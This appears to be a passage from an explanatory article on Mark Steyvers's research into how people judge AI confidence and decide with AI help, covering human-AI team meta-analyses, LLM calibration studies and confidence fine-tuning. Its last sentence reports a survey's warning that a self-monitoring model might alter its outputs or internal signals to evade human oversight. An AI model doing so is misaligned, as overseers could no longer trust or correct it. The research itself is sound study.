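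The AI can't observe engagement directly, so it estimates it from the user's decisions. It then plans ahead, weighing the benefit of giving advice now against the risk of being ignored later. Steyvers and Mayer simulated 100 decisions that alternated between familiar situations, where the user was always right without advice, and unfamiliar ones, where the user was right 30% of the time. The user made the right decision 91% of the time with the planning AI, 85% with one that always gave advice and 77% with none. In a wider set of simulations with the same settings, the figures were 87%, 84% and 65%, so choosing when to withhold advice improved accuracy by about three percentage points over always giving it. If the user was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to give advice every time.

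No people took part in this study. The simulated AI was never wrong, so keeping the user's attention was always good for the user. With an AI that makes mistakes, a user who stops listening may be better off. Steyvers and Mayer compare their work to the off-switch problem, a question in AI safety about how to build systems that let people turn them off. Mayer's *Please Don't Turn Me Off* describes a follow-up experiment with real people that compares three policies for when to give advice.

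In November 2025 the NSF gave Smyth and Steyvers $900,000 over four years to continue this work, according to UC Irvine's *Improving human-AI decision-making* (2025). Steyvers said they would look for ways to improve performance while "helping people feel empowered and in control". They plan to build measures of fairness, teamwork and control into the goals an AI optimises, and to test the results on tasks including image classification, question answering and simulated navigation.

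### What happens in the average team

Keeping people in control can reduce accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, and a person made the final decision in nearly all the systems covered. On average, the human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The teams did 0.46 better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

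Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. In one set of experiments they cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On bird photographs, people had 81% accuracy, the AI again had 73%, and the two together had 90%.

More capable AI hasn't removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only the 171 of 1,955 results where the AI was also tested alone. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although studies that divided the work may have differed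 in other ways.

These averages are consistent with the 2022 model, which combined the answers by formula and predicts little benefit from a person who is far less accurate than the AI. The 2024 analysis also found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which is harder to reconcile with Li and Steyvers's experiment. Perhaps many of those AIs were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, which would make their confidence of little use.

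People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 result, found tentative signs that teams do better when people learn whether each answer was right. The participants in Tejeda's and Li's experiments learned this after every trial, but a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or may never find out.

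## Do people know when a language model is likely to be wrong?

People in Li and Steyvers's dot-counting experiment saw a number for the AI's confidence, but chatbot users usually see only a written answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured two gaps between a model's confidence in its answers and its users' confidence in them. The calibration gap is the difference in how well calibrated the two are. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well they distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

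### Judging an answer from its explanation

The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini had answered 336 trivia questions.

For the exam questions, the team took the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. Trivia questions have no fixed options, so the team showed the model its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability the model gave to "true". Participants did not see these probabilities.

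The team measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), for which one sorts the answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |average confidence in the bin − share of right answers in the bin|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total number of answers. A lower ECE means that confidence matches accuracy more closely. Suppose someone gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right, and six are right, then gives ten more a 60% chance, and five are right. The bins are off by 30 and 10 percentage points, which average to an ECE of 0.20.

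They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC):

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence) / (all pairs)

If three right answers have confidences of 95%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.83.

The first 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence but 0.59 to 0.60 for people's confidence, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy by a lot. The calibration gap was small on trivia, where the ECE was 0.17 for people and 0.14 for the model.

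### Tone and length

The other 179 participants read explanations in nine styles, which combined three phrases ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The shortest explanations contained only the phrase and the answer, and the longest had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

People were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra words didn't help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone. Both figures are low because the team assigned the phrases regardless of the model's confidence, so an answer with "I am sure" was no more likely to be right than one with a less certain phrase.

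The prompts could change an explanation's content as well as its tone. To get an unsure explanation, the team prompted the model to explain why it wasn't sure. In one question, the model had to pick what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity, but its short "not sure" explanation ended with a different option as the correct answer. A reader could doubt the choice of velocity even if they ignored the phrase expressing uncertainty. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models reworded their default explanations instead, and the results were similar.

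### Matching the words to the confidence

The team used a simulation to test whether people would judge better if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They set two cut-offs and kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, they kept "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "I am somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "I am sure" above that. No participant used a system that worked this way, although UC Irvine's announcement (2025) describes the phrases as linked to the model's confidence during the experiment.

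| Model | Whose confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Model's | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | People's, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | People's, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Model's | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | People's, default explanations | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| PaLM 2 | People's, matched wording | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | Model's | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | People's, default explanations | 0.17 | 0.59 |
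| GPT-4o mini | People's, matched wording | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Matching narrowed both gaps for all three models. The team chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure the improvement, which overstates the improvement. But when they averaged over every pair of cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.20 and the AUC 0.65, so a little over half of the improvement remained.

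On the exam questions, participants also chose answers themselves. Matched wording helped them judge the model's answers but didn't make their own more accurate, because a person who suspects that an answer about physics is wrong still needs to know some physics to correct it. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it. A warning that the model may be wrong would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask an expert.

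### How much did the choice of questions matter?

The team picked questions so that low, medium and high model confidence were about equally common. This gave participants plenty of doubtful answers to judge, but made the models less accurate than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. Someone who knew the 85% figure and gave it as the chance that each answer was right would have looked overconfident by 22 points.

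That could explain much of the overestimation on trivia, but not the rest. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its selected questions and 63% of the full set. PaLM 2 was right on 50% and 51%, so selection made almost no difference to its accuracy, yet people were worst calibrated about PaLM 2. They may have expected the accuracy they were used to on easier, everyday questions.

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people's did. The choice of questions doesn't explain this discrimination gap either, because people and models rated the same answers. The gap matters more as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time and a user is certain of every answer, the user's ECE is only 0.05, but they can't tell which 5% of the answers are wrong.

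### Why the explanations sound so sure

Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses about the cause. The first is that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make a model's text more convincing than it should be. In this method, people compare a model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that once a model has written an answer, it continues with the text that best fits that answer, which is an argument for it. People similarly tend to remember an option as better once they have chosen it.

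The team didn't test either hypothesis. Their prompt may also have contributed, since it gave the model its answer and asked it to explain that answer, which encourages a one-sided explanation.

### Newer models

All three models are now old. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. They object to comparing models by AUC, because a model that is better at the task tends to have a higher AUC even if it is no better at judging its own answers. They prefer the M-ratio, which is 1 when confidence ratings use all the information available from the task. Every model scored between 0.5 and 1 on every task, so its confidence was informative but did not use all of that information. Their objection matters less for the discrimination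 gap, because people and models rated the same answers.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research that Steyvers co-wrote, reports that small models are overconfident in general and larger ones mainly on hard tasks. When researchers asked leading models, including GPT-5.2, for a confidence score from 0 to 100, more than 75% of the responses used just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative scores. Models built to reason at length aren't necessarily better at judging their own answers, and in one set of experiments on manipulating digits, long reasoning made them worse at it. These studies tested only models, so they can't show whether people have become better at recognizing when a model is likely to be wrong.

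### Training a model to state its confidence

A model could give users a numerical confidence score. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B did this badly by default, mostly giving scores such as 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. They tried to improve the scores by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on examples of the desired behaviour.

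To make the training examples, the researchers asked the model each question ten times and counted how often its most common answer came up. They then checked how often answers with that count were right. If answers that come up eight times in ten are right only 35% of the time, the model should learn to state a confidence of about 35%. Each example paired the model's most common answer, right or wrong, with a confidence score set this way. The trained model gives its score in a single response, so users don't have to ask ten times.

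The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini. For the first three tests, the team trained the model on other questions from the same set. For the last three, they trained it on the first three sets combined.

| Test | AUC before | AUC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
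| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The training didn't make the answers more accurate, which is expected because the examples never identified the right answer. Discrimination improved on every test, though by less in the new subjects. Calibration got worse on common misconceptions, where it had been good. The "before" errors in the first three rows are larger than they would be in ordinary use because the team had removed many questions the model answered the same way every time, which tend to be easy.

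The team had to check the counts against the right answers to get good calibration, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times in a row. When they trained the model to report the raw count instead, discrimination was about the same but the ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on either this task or confidence scores alone didn't reliably improve the other. Training on both gave GPT-4.1 mini better confidence scores in the new subjects than training on confidence scores alone. Joint training improved Llama's confidence scores too, but made it slightly worse at choosing between questions than training on that task alone. The models seem to have learned two separate skills rather than one general ability to judge when they are right.

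### How people compare

Steyvers and Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist at Irvine, compared these abilities with human ones in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025). People and models both tend to be overconfident, and both may base confidence on consistency. On one theory, a person feels sure when the same answer keeps coming to mind, which resembles asking a model the same question ten times and seeing whether the answers agree. Models also translate phrases like "probably" into numbers much as people do. But models are worse than people at separating a speaker's belief from their own when interpreting an uncertain statement.

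Training seems to affect people and language models differently. Fine-tuning can improve both calibration and discrimination in a model. Feedback can reduce overconfidence in people, but Steyvers and Peters say there is no evidence that it helps people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In an April 2025 preprint of the same article, they had written that training can improve both calibration and discrimination in people, so the evidence may not be settled.

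### Learning to correct a miscalibrated AI

Judging someone else's answers may be easier to learn. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. People said whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The colours were equally common, so people could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

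The AI was right half the time, and each person saw one of four versions of it. The overconfident version's confidence, for example, was typically 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so the best strategy was to believe it only when its confidence was above 75%.

| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
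|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 trials. They had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In the group that faced this reversed pattern, 44% of people never got reliably above chance, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

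Li and Steyvers explained the learning with the formula that Steyvers and Turner had used in 2014 to correct people's forecasts. Here it describes how the user turns the AI's stated confidence into a belief that the AI is right. The log-odds of that belief are w times the log-odds of the stated confidence, plus b, where w is the weight the user gives to the AI's confidence and b is their general trust in the AI. After each trial, the user compares their belief with what happened (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts b and w in proportion to the error.

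Suppose b is 0.6 and w is 0.69, about the average starting values. When the AI reports 80%, the user's belief is 83%. If the AI then turns out to be wrong, b falls to 0.22 and w to 0.63, based on the learning rates estimated for people with the overconfident AI. The next time the AI reports 80%, the user's belief is only 75%. With the reversed AI, the people who learned ended up with a negative w, while the others ignored its confidence and ended up with a w near zero.

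These conditions were much easier than ordinary use. The AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, while the language models in the 2025 study had AUCs below 0.8. People also saw the AI's confidence as a number and got immediate feedback, which chatbot users rarely do. The experiment shows that people can correct for bias in a strong confidence signal, but it doesn't show that they can make good use of a weak one.

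In 2022, Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou argued that showing an AI as more confident than it is can improve the decisions people make with it. That could work if people give good advice too little weight. But if users learn to discount the exaggeration, as they did in Li and Steyvers's experiment, the benefit may not last.

### What Steyvers has said in public

In the January 2025 announcement from UC Irvine, Steyvers called people's overconfidence in language models "a significant concern", particularly when critical decisions depend on their output. He said that users are at risk when they can't tell how reliable an answer is, and that developers could help by making the wording reflect the model's confidence.

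Steyvers was blunter that September in Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025). He said OpenAI was taking "small steps that are good" but was nowhere near where it needed to be, and that "It's not frequent enough that GPT says 'I don't know'." By the standards of his own research, more such answers would help only if they replaced wrong ones.

In the 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues, including Steyvers, warn that a model that is better at monitoring and regulating itself might also change its outputs or internal signals to evade human oversight.
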